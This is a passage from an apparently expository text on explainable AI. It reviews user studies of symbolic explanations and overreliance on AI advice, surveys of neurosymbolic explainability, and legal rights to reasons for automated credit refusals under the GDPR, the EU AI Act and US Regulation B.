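Another way to fit an explanation into the window is to leave out details. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of doing this, removal and clustering. In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower that lives in water or mud needs water. Removal deletes a condition that makes no difference among the cases at hand. If every flower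 has spiky leaves, for instance, that condition can go. Clustering merges conditions that lead to the same conclusion, so "water" and "mud" become "water or mud".

Online participants studied two positive examples with explanations, then judged six new cases without any. They did this for flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Random assignment gave 19 people the full explanations, 19 the clustered ones, 15 the ones with details removed, and 44 a version with both changes. (The paper gives a total of 99, although these groups add up to 97.)

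People who received clustered explanations were more accurate than those who received the full ones (p = 0.009). People whose explanations combined clustering and removal were both more accurate (p = 0.016) and faster (p = 0.018) than those who received the full ones. Removal alone made no significant difference to accuracy. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The first claim has more direct support, since removal alone did not make people significantly faster.

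The effects are modest. The type of explanation accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy between participants, calculated from the published test statistic. The four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and neither accuracy result has a p-value below 0.0083, the threshold that a strict correction for six comparisons would require.

Although some groups learned more than others, the groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how useful they found the explanations. A company that chose between these explanations by asking customers which they found helpful could easily miss the better one.

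Removing a condition can also make a rule wrong. The spiky leaves are irrelevant only because every flower in the set has them. Someone who learned the shorter rule would expect a smooth-leaved flower that met the other two conditions to have a scent, which the original rule does not support. A bank would create the same problem if it left out a condition that all of this year's applicants met but one of next year's did not.

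In earlier experiments of this kind, experts wrote the templates that turned logic into sentences. A language model could do this with much less work, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that the model's explanations are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing which examples to learn from. Language models used as judges rated the explanations highly, but people who read them did no better than people who learned alone. This is another reason to doubt the high scores that a language model gave NEURON's texts about heart failure.

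### Wrong advice with good reasons

The experiments described so far taught people rules that were correct for the task. The test is harder when an adviser makes mistakes, and results for understanding, trust and decisions then often diverge.

Short rules seem to help people predict what a model will do better than feature scores do. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who designed the Anchors tool, reported in *Anchors* that people who saw its rules predicted a model's output on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw a weight for each feature. This is probably because a rule shows which cases it covers, so people can avoid guessing about the others, while a list of weights doesn't show where it applies.

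Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, gave people advice on insulin doses for diabetes with a rule, an example or no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern on three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* People did better with the system's help, but explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

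An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people accept 70% of its advice, whether right or wrong. They decide 62 cases correctly, 56 by accepting good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. If an explanation simply raises acceptance to 80% for good and bad advice alike, they decide 68 cases correctly but catch only 4 of the system's 20 errors instead of 6. The explanation looks helpful because the system is usually right.

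The effect of an explanation may also depend on who receives it and how much time they take. Earlier studies cited in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024) found that explanations could help novices work with an AI system but did not necessarily help experts, and that people given explanations could decide faster but less accurately.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit.

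This result favours justifications made of separate, checkable statements. A loan officer can check "two recent defaults" against the credit record in a minute, but cannot check a network's weights. This format would help less with the faulty leave rule, which had "at least 12 months" instead of "more than 12 months", because someone would have to compare the rule with the policy to notice the error. These are inferences from experiments on mazes and insulin doses, since none of the experiments gave real applicants a symbolic justification for a refusal.

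### How few systems reach this stage

Reviews suggest that a minority of neurosymbolic studies address explanation and that even fewer include tests with users. Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, found that 28% of the 167 papers they reviewed addressed explainability or trustworthiness.

Michel–Delétie and Sarker reviewed 54 papers from 2021 and 2022 with trustworthiness as a central aim, and all but two were about interpretability. Even in this group, they cite only five with user studies and call the practice "far from" universal. If there were no others, about one interpretability paper in ten included a user study. They add that researchers often don't assess whether the explanations match how the system decided.

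A larger and more recent review, *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), also describes studies with human subjects as scarce. It covered 273 studies of symbolic explanation for deep learning, published between 2017 and June 2025. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, found that researchers often evaluate a new method on synthetic data and toy tasks tailored to it. Good results on such tasks are weak evidence that the explanations would be usable elsewhere.

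Many of these systems may not be very explainable. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 studies into five classes by explainability, based on whether a person can read the representation passed between the neural and symbolic parts and follow the final decision. They put 74 studies in the lowest class, 110 in the next, and only 7 in the top three combined.

Zhang and Sheng apply a strict standard. Their lowest class includes *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, the paper that introduced the term "reasoning shortcut", even though its method applies explicit rules to named concepts. They put it there because a neural network extracts the concepts in a way that nobody can observe. A more lenient standard would count the rules as an explanation of the last step. They also based the classification on reading papers, so it doesn't measure what users could do with the explanations.

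### Reasons that applicants can demand

Some people have a legal right to reasons, whether or not experiments show that reasons help. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The case concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

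The court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

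Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The organization using the system, in this case the bank, must provide the explanation. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

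The date when Article 86 starts to apply has become less clear. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the listed uses, including credit, they now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the article depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so applicants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

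In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply say that an applicant missed the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the lender must describe factors it actually considered or scored, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Stan and colleagues note that the duty also applies if the lender uses a complex algorithm.

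The table gives one interpretation of which justifications could meet each duty. It is not settled law, because the court in C-203/22 did not assess these methods and courts have had little opportunity to interpret Article 86.

| Justification | GDPR after C-203/22 | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the network's weights | No, unintelligible | No, unintelligible | No, not specific reasons |
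| Decision tree fitted to the network | Doubtful, not the procedure applied | Doubtful, may misstate the main elements | Only if the network relied on the same factors |
| SHAP values | Doubtful without further explanation | Partly | Possibly, as a way to select factors |
| Short sufficient reason | Probably helps, may not be enough alone | Partly, the system's role is missing | Probably |
| Smallest change that would reverse the refusal | Probably, close to the court's own suggestion | Partly, the system's role is missing | Probably, if it names the principal factors |
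| Derivation from the rules that made the decision | Probably, if in plain language | Probably, with an account of the system's role | Probably |
| A language model's account of its own reasoning | No, unless other evidence confirms it | No, unless other evidence confirms it | No, unless other evidence confirms it |

Stan and colleagues are more optimistic about extracted rules. They argue that these rules map readily onto the standard reason codes American lenders use, and that explicit rules fit the GDPR's phrase better than opaque feature scores do. The format suits both purposes, but the EU court referred to principles "actually applied", and the American commentary to factors actually considered. An extracted rule may not describe how the network decided a particular applicant's case, so a bank would have to check the reasons in each letter against the network.

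The American commentary also permits a method that can give different reasons from a solver's. A lender may select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The earlier scoring rule gives 3 points for income, 2 for a stable job, 2 for a clean record and 1 for a savings account, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. If half of all applicants have each feature, an applicant with only the income scores 3 and is 1 point below average on the job, 1 on the record and 0.5 on savings. A lender that gave three reasons would include the missing savings account, but opening one would raise her score only to 4, and she would be refused again. A solver would leave out savings, because without the job and the clean record she would be refused even with a savings account, and gaining either of them would be enough for approval.

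None of the three duties clearly requires the bank to defend its policy. A letter could accurately state that two recent defaults led to the refusal without explaining why two defaults should matter. The bank could also meet the duty to give reasons even if one of the defaults belonged to someone else with the same name, but the applicant would then know which entry to dispute.
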